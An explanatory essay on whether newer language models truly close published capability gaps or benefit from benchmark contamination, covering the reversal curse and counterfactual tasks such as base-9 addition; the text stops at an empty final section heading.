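# Have Language Models Closed a Known Gap, or Learned the Test?

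## Why a published failure may disappear

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage each model gets right. Most benchmarks cover a wide field, such as programming or school mathematics. A probe is a narrower test that researchers build to expose a specific failure or inconsistency. It often pairs a task that a model does well with a closely related one that it does badly.

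In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme clearly and correctly. But when they had it write in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, and in a further exchange it seemed to recognize this. A person who could explain the scheme that well and spot the failed rhyme would be very unlikely to have written it.

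Newer models often pass a probe that earlier ones failed. A gap closure occurs when a difference in performance that a probe had shown disappears in later models. The models may have improved at what the probe was about, but publication may also have helped them pass. It puts the questions on the internet, often with answers and commentary, and much of the next models' training text comes from there. Developers also read the papers and may train their models to fix the reported failures. A pass after publication is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the same pass before it.

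### How a test gets into training

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of training in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In pretraining, developers collect text from web pages, books and code, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). They remove duplicates and junk, then have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token a little more probable. This can take months for a large commercial model. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

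In fine-tuning, which comes next, the model trains on a far smaller set of examples, typically an instruction together with a good answer, sometimes with the reasoning written out. People write some of these examples and larger models write others. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can give a score of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one.

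A published test can enter at any of these points. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists the usual routes: web scrapers collect the test's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that reproduce its problems; fine-tuning sets include benchmark-like questions and answers; and some developers deliberately add test questions. In reinforcement learning, a test question with a checkable answer is a convenient practice problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found questions related to test questions in every training stage of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data.

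Information about a test can also reach a model without any of the questions entering the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying of the same held-out set as one way a test can leak. A held-out set is a set of test questions that developers keep out of training, usually by keeping them private. If a developer tries twenty mixtures of training text and keeps the one whose model scores best on such a set, the developer has used the test to choose the model.

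A test's presence in the training data does not prove that it raised a model's score. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted the correct answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training text. The effect grew with the number of repetitions, and further training could remove it, although 144 repetitions, the most they used, still left a measurable effect. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the effect can return after it fades. They continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each, they added five copies of two tests to the first 2 billion tokens: GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises). The contaminated models' scores jumped, then sank to roughly the level of the uncontaminated versions. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning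 on clean practice questions then reopened the gap, to more than 2 percentage points in all but one of the reported comparisons. An audit right after pretraining could therefore miss contamination that affects the finished model's scores.

### What each explanation predicts

The main way to tell the explanations apart is to test models on fresh items, which are questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in a published test that a person or program writes after the test is published. It also helps to put the same problem in a new form and to use a different test of the same ability.

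If general improvement closed the gap, the newer model solves the old questions because it has become better at the underlying task. The wording and origin of a question should then matter little, so scores should rise together on the original questions, reworded versions and newly written ones. This explanation predicts transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from those the model trained on.

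Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. If the copies are verbatim and the model has seen them enough, it can return a stored answer without working out the problem. Its score on the published questions then rises, while its score on new ones stays roughly the same. A small change to a published question can hurt accuracy especially, because the model may give the old answer to what is now a different problem.

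Sometimes there is direct evidence that a model has seen the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers from the GAIR group gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base one problem from HumanEval, a programming test. The model answered it, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble". None of that text was in the prompt. Across many such runs, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with their solutions.

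Soft contamination is harder to detect. It comes from semantic duplicates, which are training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach how to solve it. Spiesberger and colleagues cite an MBPP exercise that requires a function to flatten a nested list, turning lists within lists into one plain list. The Olmo 3 data contain a differently written function that does the same job. A filter that looks for shared strings will usually miss it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by meaning as well as by wording.

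Soft contamination can raise scores on fresh items as well as published ones, since a model trained on variants of one question may also learn the pattern behind similar questions. Scores on a related test should stay flat. Improvement on unseen questions from the same test but not on related tests is called shallow generalization, and Spiesberger and colleagues mostly found that pattern when they fine-tuned models on semantic duplicates.

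Training on the test task means practising on material of the same kind as the test, but not on the test questions themselves. A model might practise on multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam, or on thousands of other word problems before GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they show how badly it distorts comparisons. They split 56 models into those released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding such material to pretraining. At equal training compute, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same task practice, both leads shrank to about half a point, statistically indistinguishable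 from zero.

In another test, the researchers changed only the format of the questions. In the usual MMLU format, the model sees four lettered options and picks one. In a "cloze" format, it sees the question alone, and the researchers take as its answer whichever option it rates the most probable continuation. With cloze questions, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, and then they led by 11 or 12 points. Better handling of multiple choice would produce this pattern, but memorizing the questions would not easily do so. The researchers compared models at equal training compute, so the finding doesn't rule out real gains from scale.

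A targeted fix is a change to training or instructions that a developer makes to remove one known failure. After a published test exposes failures in rhyming, for example, a developer might generate a few thousand rhyming exercises, or add a sentence about checking rhymes to the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The model should then do better on the published questions and on new items of the same form, while similar failures that nobody has publicized would remain. From the outside, this can look like training on the test task. The difference is the developer's aim, which often only the developer's records could establish. The fix helps a user who wants rhyming verse, but it is weak evidence about whether the model now follows other rules it can explain.

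Finally, a failure may disappear because the testing conditions changed, even if the model hardly did. The new test may use a prompt that calls for step-by-step reasoning, or a scoring rule that no longer rejects answers for their layout. The harness, the software around a model during a test, controls its memory, tools and number of attempts. A model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 92% if it had five independent tries at each and needed only one success. Running the older model again under the new conditions is an unusually clean check of this explanation. If the older model also passes, better training did not close the gap.

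The table gives each explanation's prediction as if it acted alone.

| Explanation | Published questions | Fresh items of the same form | New forms | Other tests of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Rise | Rise about as much | Rise | Rise |
| Exact contamination | Rise | Little change | Little change; old answers may reappear | Little change |
| Soft contamination | Rise | Rise, sometimes as much | Smaller gain | Little change |
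| Training on the test task | Rise | Rise about as much | Gain shrinks or vanishes | Rise only if they share the practised form |
| Targeted fix | Rise | Rise if the fix covers the form | Depends on how broad the fix is | Little change |
| New prompt, harness or scoring | Rise, for the older model too | Same | Same, if the new conditions apply | Same, if the new conditions apply |

Real models do not always follow these tendencies. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, fine-tuning after a leak raised scores only on the leaked tests, as the table would suggest, but reinforcement learning after the same leak also raised scores on related tests that had never leaked. A gain on a related test therefore does not quite rule out contamination.

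### Published questions against fresh ones

Suppose researchers publish a probe, and an older model scores 40% on it. Two years later, a newer model scores 90%. The researchers then write new items and compare both models on them.

| | Published questions | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 38% |
| Newer model | 90% | 60% |
| Gain | 50 points | 22 points |

The apparent gain is 50 points on the published questions, but 22 on questions that neither model can have seen. Exact contamination is the most obvious possible explanation for the 28-point difference.

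That reading assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The older model's scores, 40% and 38%, suggest that they are, but only at that model's level, and only if it predates the probe and so cannot have trained on it. Suppose the published set is 40% easy, 50% medium and 10% hard, and the fresh set is 38% easy, 22% medium and 40% hard. An older model that solves only easy questions would score 40% and 38%, and a newer one that also solves medium questions would score 90% and 60%. These are the same scores as in the table, without any contamination. The sets therefore have to match across the whole range of difficulty, and checking that requires testing models or people of several ability levels who have seen neither set.

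A surplus could also arise by chance if the samples are small. With 100 questions in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, the surplus has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 28-point surplus would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 25 questions in each set, the standard error doubles to about 18 points, and the same surplus would be weak evidence.

Kocyigit and Yildirim use a similar subtraction, which they call the contamination-gap difference. They take the contaminated model's lead over its clean twin on GSM8K and subtract its lead on GSMPlus, an altered version of the same problems. Because the twins differ only in the leak, the leads can be attributed to it. Outsiders who study a commercial model have no clean twin, only an older model that differs in size, data, training method and much else, so they can find a surplus this way but can't identify its cause.

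General improvement might account for all of the remaining 22 points or for very few. Fresh items share the form of the published ones, so a model that has practised that form gains on both. Semantic duplicates in the training data, a targeted fix or a more generous harness can also raise both scores. Separating these explanations requires new question forms, other tests of the same ability, and a rerun of the older model under the newer conditions.

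The 28 points estimate how much exposure added to the score, not the share of questions that leaked. These differ because a model may have memorized a question it could have solved anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a harsher correction that marks an answer wrong whenever the model can reproduce the question, which lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6. The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, since it gives no credit for leaked questions the model could have worked out.

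Several explanations can hold at once, and they often seem to. The GAIR researchers also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on 89 programming tasks. It solved 83.8% of the familiar versions and 68.0% after changes to the requirements or starting code. In 9 of 63 tasks on a different test, it stated hidden grading rules that its instructions did not include, while its predecessor did so in one. The model was probably exposed to some test material. But it can clearly program, since it solved two thirds of the altered tasks, and part of the 15.8-point drop may be due only to the altered tasks being harder. When a gap closes in this way, the useful question is how many points each cause contributed.

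## Recalling a fact in the opposite direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also name the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model often cannot. A model trained on a fact only in the order "A is B" learns to get from A to B, but not from B to A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes explicit that the reversed question has to use the inverse relation, so "Mary is Tom's mother" becomes "Tom is Mary's son", not "Tom is Mary's mother".

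For their main experiment, the researchers invented people so that they could control whether the name or the description came first in the training documents. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Daphne Barrington, for example, became the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements work both ways. Every statement came in 30 paraphrases. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, then used new wordings to test it on the facts that had appeared in only one order. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

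| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a model can match a name exactly more easily than a long description.

A model might have learned a fact too weakly to output it, so the researchers also measured the probabilities the model assigned to names. Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set. None of 12 training runs, across four model sizes, showed a statistically significant difference. Enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents did not help, and a Llama model failed in the same way.

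In the paper's best-known test, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 who the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities were. It could name a parent in 79% of cases, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it ten times for a child of each parent, and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked for her son. The two percentages have different bases, because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Its score for naming the parent in those pairs is therefore 100% by construction.

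Berglund and colleagues called this result tentative because they did not know what GPT-4 had trained on. GPT-4 may also have withheld some answers. When a writer at The Decoder, a technology news site, asked it about Pfeiffer's son, it declined to answer, citing privacy. The researchers therefore tested Llama-1 models that had not been trained to refuse questions, and these models also named parents far more often than children.

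### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a statement about an invented person before the reversed question, every size of GPT-3 scored between 97% and 100%, including a version with only 350 million parameters. So the models can make the inference, but they have trouble when they must recall the fact from their parameters.

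When the statement is in the prompt, the model uses all the earlier words to compute each new one, so it can find the description and copy the name beside it. After training, the sentence is gone, and only its effect on the parameters remains. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, described that effect in the discussion under the forum post where Berglund, Tong and colleagues announced their paper. Part of the network recognizes "Tom" followed by "Cruise" and raises the probability of "Mary", then "Lee", then "Pfeiffer". This works like a lookup table with an entry under Cruise. Getting from Pfeiffer to Cruise takes a separate entry, and training on the forward sentence does not create one, because it adjusts the parameters only to make each next word more probable given the words before it.

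Models can learn what inverse relations mean. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families. After training on "A is the father of B", the models could identify A's son with more than 95% accuracy in the best settings. That question needs the inverse relation but keeps A before B. The models did far worse when asked who B's father was, although the training sentence states it. For people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

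The standard architecture, the transformer, does not rule out reversal either. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary transformers on facts about people, using a single learned vector for each person instead of a name. Many facts appeared in both directions, and the test covered people whose facts appeared in only one. The models usually ranked the right answer first or close to it. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-part name, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They suspect that a transformer forms one representation of a person when it reads a name and another when it is about to write that name, and that ordinary training does not link the two.

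### What publication did to the celebrity questions

The parent questions tested reversal only while the training text seldom named the parent before the child, and that changed after the research was published. Berglund and colleagues illustrated the missing order with the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". Their forum post linked to the full list of celebrities and parents, and journalists and commenters discussed the Pfeiffer question at length. A later paper on fixing the problem used Cruise's birth as its worked example, with a version of the sentence that puts his mother first.

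Zero To Mastery, an online school, tells students in an exercise that newer models probably answer the Pfeiffer question correctly, then asks whether this means the reversal curse is over. As a hint, it suggests comparing the study's release date with the model's training data cutoff.

Contamination undermines this test more than most. A model might have solved a leaked arithmetic problem anyway, but once the training text contains "Pfeiffer's son is Cruise", the question no longer requires any reversal. A correct answer then shows only that the model can recall a fact in the order it learned it. The Cruise example was also unreliable from the start. Berglund and colleagues noted in their post that GPT-4 sometimes got it right with a different prompt, and they expected more reliable failures for less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's.

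Invented facts remain usable because a new set is easy to make if the old one leaks. A researcher who makes up new names and pairs them at random can be practically certain that no earlier text contains the pairing, and can choose which order the model trains on. The design requires access to fine-tuning, which developers do not offer for every model, and brief fine-tuning on short artificial sentences may not behave like pretraining on the web. Berglund and colleagues concede this but cite two supporting studies from the same period. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on artificial data and found that they also completely failed to reverse facts. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influence a pretrained model's output, and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence.

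### Tests of newer models

There seems to be no sound retest of the original finding on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. A retest would have to teach them invented facts in one order and ask for them in the other. In the closest study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used real facts instead. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The answer to a direct question is whichever of two things comes second in the article, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes first. They compared recall only on facts that a model could complete when given the article's text up to that point, so that not knowing a fact would not count as failing to reverse it.

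Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

Nine points is much less than GPT-4's gap on the celebrities' parents, but the comparison is weak evidence of progress because the facts are different, and a fact in Wikipedia often appears elsewhere on the web in the opposite order. GPT-5 may have seen most of these facts in both orders and failed on the rest. That would produce a small average gap even if it were no better at reversing facts it had seen in only one order. When researchers controlled the order, small recent models still failed. Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 billion) both stayed near zero in the opposite direction after ordinary fine-tuning on one order, in experiments described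 below.

Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions, in which the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only in retrieving it. An earlier experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, suggests another reading. They fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities. For people whose name had come first in training, the models scored below 4% when asked to produce the name from the description, but picked the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time. For people whose description had come first, they chose at close to the chance rate of 25%, even though they could name 85% to 94% of the same people without options.

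This odd result makes sense if the models start from names. Given four names to choose from, a model can recall the description that followed each name in training and choose the person whose description fits. That works only for people whose name came before their description in training. When Lin and colleagues had models write down the relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name. A model can therefore answer a reversed multiple-choice question using forward recall alone, so a correct answer does not show that it has stored the fact in reverse.

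### Reversing the training text

The most direct remedy is to train on text in the missing order too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both as written and reversed. They tried four ways of reversing: token by token, word by word, word by word with names kept whole, and in random segments that keep their internal order. With names kept whole, "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". The model still predicts each word from the ones before it, but it must now produce "Cruise" after seeing "Pfeiffer". The garbled grammar does little harm, since the model can treat reversed text as a second language.

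When invented celebrities were introduced name first, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to 90% with names kept whole, and to 99% with random segments. Producing a description from a name was harder. Random segments raised accuracy from 4% to 70%, but keeping names whole barely helped because it still scrambles long phrases such as descriptions.

Results on real people were much weaker. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in this way and gave it ten tries at each question about a celebrity's parent. It named the child 10.4% of the time, against 3.9% for a conventional model trained with the same amount of computation. Because every text appears twice, the model also trains on half as much distinct text for the same computation, although its average on standard benchmarks fell by only 0.6 points in the random-segment version.

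One of their experiments shows how narrow such a fix can be. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. After reverse training, a model could give a person's full name about 99% of the time from all six facts about them, but 0% of the time from the birth date alone. In the reversed biographies, the name comes after the other facts, and the model seems to have learned to produce it from all of them together.

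### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, avoid reversed text altogether. They add statements that link a person to themselves and so carry no new information. For 100 randomly matched couples, their training set contains three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (six copies)
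- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The test question is "The wife of Bob is?", and no training example leads from Bob's name to Alice's. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered about 50% of these questions correctly, compared with almost none when it was trained only on the forward facts. A version of the test about parents and children gave similar results.

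Ma and colleagues explain the effect with a proof about a one-layer transformer. In simplified form, the model's weights make up a grid, with a column for each name in a question and a row for each possible answer. Many grids fit the training facts, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards one with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the grid's singular values, and it is low when a few shared patterns account for all the entries.

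In an example with a single couple, the matrix has a 1 in the entry from Alice to Bob, some number x between 0 and 1 in the entry from Bob to Alice, and 0 elsewhere. Its norm is 1 + x, which is smallest at x = 0, so minimizing it leaves the reverse link empty. The identity statements add a 1 to the entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. The norm then falls from √5, or about 2.24, at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so minimizing it fills in the reverse link.

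The effect is fragile in a real language model. With the simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse. Accuracy approached 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but fell to 10% for names of three tokens. The model also tended to learn a shortcut from the second kind of example. It repeated whatever name followed "wife", and so answered that Bob's wife is Bob. The recipe shows that a model can infer some reversals that are absent from its training data, but the test used 100 couples and a model with 1 billion parameters, so it does not show that developers could repair a large model this way.

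### Masking, and what it changes inside the model

Masking means hiding parts of a text and training the model to fill them in. In masked language modelling, the model can use the words on both sides of each gap. For models that predict only from left to right, developers can put a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence and train the model to produce the complete one. If the gap hides the name that comes first in the sentence, the model has to predict it from the words that follow.

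Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared both methods with ordinary next-token training, then looked inside the models. They call the first item in a fact its source and the second its target. In their tests, many facts appear in both directions during training, while the facts in the test set appear only forwards. They used four datasets:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 abstract symbols and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which makes 40,000 three-token statements. The test covers 200 facts.
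- Nonsense Entities has 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity contains the invented people of Berglund and colleagues.
- Semantic Structure arranges 110 categories with nonsense names in a hierarchy, as dogs belong to mammals.

Ordinary training stayed near 0% on reversed questions, and both masking methods did better. The table shows the three datasets on which the researchers could also run a control that never hid the source.

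| Dataset | Ordinary training | Left-to-right model with masking | Masked language modelling | Masking, but source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% | 0% |

The two masking columns do not isolate the effect of the method, because the models also differed. On the language datasets, the left-to-right model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, and the masked language model was BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million. The invented celebrities had also been online since 2023, before Gemma 3 came out, so it may already have been trained on them. But Gemma 3 scored near zero under ordinary training, which suggests that any earlier exposure had not taught it the reversals.

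Reversed questions ask for the source. In the control, training never required the model to predict the source, and accuracy on these questions dropped to zero even though the model had seen the name. In another test, Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the target during training, then asked for it in the ordinary forward direction. The masked model again scored 0%, although the target had been visible at every training step.

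The successful models had learned more than that two names belong together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", which would be false. A model that had only learned to associate the two names might have given that answer.

The researchers tested whether a model stores a fact once or twice by recording its internal activity at the point where it produces the missing name. They measured the distance between the activity for a fact and the activity for its reverse, averaged over 20 facts. If the model used one shared record for both directions, the two patterns should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. They were far apart under both masking methods.

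The patterns for a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be related in a regular way, if the same step always led from one to the other. To test this, the researchers subtracted the pattern for each reverse from the pattern for its fact, and did the same for pairs of facts that were not reversals. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked language model, it confused reversals mainly with pairs that shared a source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction.

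The evidence for this is suggestive at best. As the researchers acknowledge, a linear probe cannot detect a connection that follows a curved or more complicated rule. They also took the measurements at the moment of answering, when one pattern has to lead to "femp" and the other to "glon", so some distance between the patterns is expected even if both come from one record. The two analyses also give different results on one detail. Measured by distance, the left-to-right model groups facts more strongly by their source, but the probe results suggest that the masked language model does.

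### Whether two entries are a problem

How a model stores facts may not matter if its answers are right. The masked models reversed facts they had seen only forwards, and they got the relation right. Coda-Forno and colleagues allow that one could call this real generalization and treat the storage as an implementation detail.

In the discussion under the forum post, one commenter expected training on reversed text to work but thought it would sidestep the interesting question of why learning "A is B" does not teach "B is A". Owain Evans, who co-wrote the paper, guessed that people also learn in one direction, though he called this highly speculative. On this view, people can use most facts both ways because they practise them both ways, as in repeating "casa, house, casa, house", and they struggle to recite the alphabet backwards because they never practise it.

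Separate entries do cause a practical problem when a fact changes. Wang and Sun cite work showing that when researchers edit a fact inside a model, the reverse does not change with it. After such an edit, a model could name a company's new director and still link the old director to the company. A test of reversal on unchanged facts would miss this. To learn whether masking had repaired the mechanism or only corrected the answers, researchers would need to edit a fact in one direction and then ask about it in both.

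The repair also works only for what the training covered. The models failed completely when the source was never a prediction target, and the reverse-trained models could not name a person from a birth date. A general ability to reverse facts should not depend so closely on which words developers happened to hide or move.

### Searching memory in writing

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have another way to find a reversed fact, even if they haven't stored it in that direction. When asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model can list famous actors, recall each one's mother in the familiar direction, and stop when it finds a match.

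Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mostly helps a model locate a stored fact, rather than search through candidates. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not reliably state, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. But a search through candidates would give the same pattern, because it too succeeds only if the model has stored the forward fact.

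A successful search closes the gap for someone who wants the answer, though it takes extra computation. It works around the failure described in the original finding rather than fixing it. The search also depends on guessing the right candidate, which is feasible when the question is about a film star's mother but nearly hopeless when the answer is an obscure person whom nothing in the question brings to mind.

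Researchers could use invented facts to test which of these is happening. They could teach a reasoning model facts about several thousand made-up people, always giving the name before the description, and then ask it for names from descriptions, with and without a list of possible names in the prompt. The list should help a lot if the model relies on searching through names, but very little if it has stored the link from description to name.

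## Familiar tasks with changed rules

A model can also learn a procedure in one form only. A model that adds ordinary numbers correctly may have learned how addition works, or it may have learned many sums and some habits that hold only in base 10. Its score on ordinary sums does not distinguish the two. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to tell them apart by changing one rule of a familiar task, and they called the new versions counterfactual tasks. This goes further than changing the names and numbers in a problem, which leaves the method the same.

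Their simplest example is addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written as 10. In 27 + 62, the right column adds up to nine, which gives 0 with 1 carried. The left column, 2 plus 6 plus the carried 1, also adds up to nine, so the answer is 100. The method is the same in base 10, except that a column carries at ten instead of nine, so the same digits give 89. A model that answers 89 has clearly used the familiar base-10 rule, since base 9 has no digit 9.

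A model could also fail because it misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on which rule applies. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10. In base 9, GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time but got only 23.4% of two-digit sums right, compared with 100% in base 10.

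The table shows some of GPT-4's results on the 11 tasks when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
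| Completing a trio in the card game SET | The numbers must be two alike and one different | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess result is worse than it looks. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%.

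Wu and colleagues argue that a model can both reason and recite. GPT-4 usually did better than chance under the changed rules, and 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%. These scores come from a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, so they describe an early model rather than current ones.

### How a changed rule becomes familiar

The test works only if the changed rule is rare in the training data. GPT-4's results in other bases suggest how much this matters. Without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so they appear far more often in that data.

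Publishing a base-9 test can make base 9 familiar too. Wu and colleagues released their code, their generated problems and the models' answers. A few lines of code can produce unlimited further base-9 sums with correct answers to train on. A model could also memorize all the two-digit sums, because base 9 has only 72 two-digit numbers, which make 5,184 ordered pairs.

If a later model scores 98% in base 9, it may therefore have learned a second fixed rule alongside the first. New base-9 sums would not reveal this, because the model would apply the second rule to them too, so new test items need to use a new rule.

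Some of the original rules were not very unusual. Swapped knights and bishops occur in a real chess variant, and some programming languages number lists from 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how often a model had encountered each condition, and that the gap might have been larger under entirely new conditions.

### Drawing a rule at random

A program can draw the rule instead of a researcher choosing one that seems rare. The ten digits, for example, can be put in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose the program draws this one:

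| Digit | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With the digits reordered, 27 stands for seventy-six and 62 for eighty-seven. Their sum, one hundred and sixty-three, is written 875. To check comprehension, a researcher could ask what comes after 24, which stands for seventy-nine. The answer is 63, which stands for eighty. If every question uses a new digit order, the model cannot rely on a memorized table of sums.

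Success would show that the model can take an arbitrary rule from its prompt and follow it throughout a calculation. The model might still not understand carrying in general, because it could translate the digits into ordinary ones, add as usual, and translate back. Wu and colleagues warn that some of their own tasks allow such shortcuts, and suspect this is why scores on the logic task stayed fairly high. If the program also chose the base at random, the model would have to carry at an unfamiliar value.

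*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tests models on small artificial languages drawn at random. Each language is the set of strings accepted by a machine that has a few states and moves between them as it reads letters. The language models had to predict the next letter. With or without step-by-step reasoning, they did worse than n-gram models, which only count which letters have tended to follow the last few. This failure differs from answering 89 in base 9, because the model has to work out the rule for itself and has no familiar version of the task to revert to.

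Developers can also train on random rules. A model that practised on thousands of digit orders would get better at this kind of exercise without memorizing any one order. How far such practice carries over to other tasks may depend on the training method. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on generated puzzles about short programs. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions improved on programs of the same kind but got worse on programs with a different structure. Models trained with reinforcement learning also improved on word problems and on programs with loops, which the training set did not contain. A high score on random digit orders could therefore reflect a narrow skill or a broad one, and researchers would have to test the model on a different kind of changed rule to find out which.

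### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

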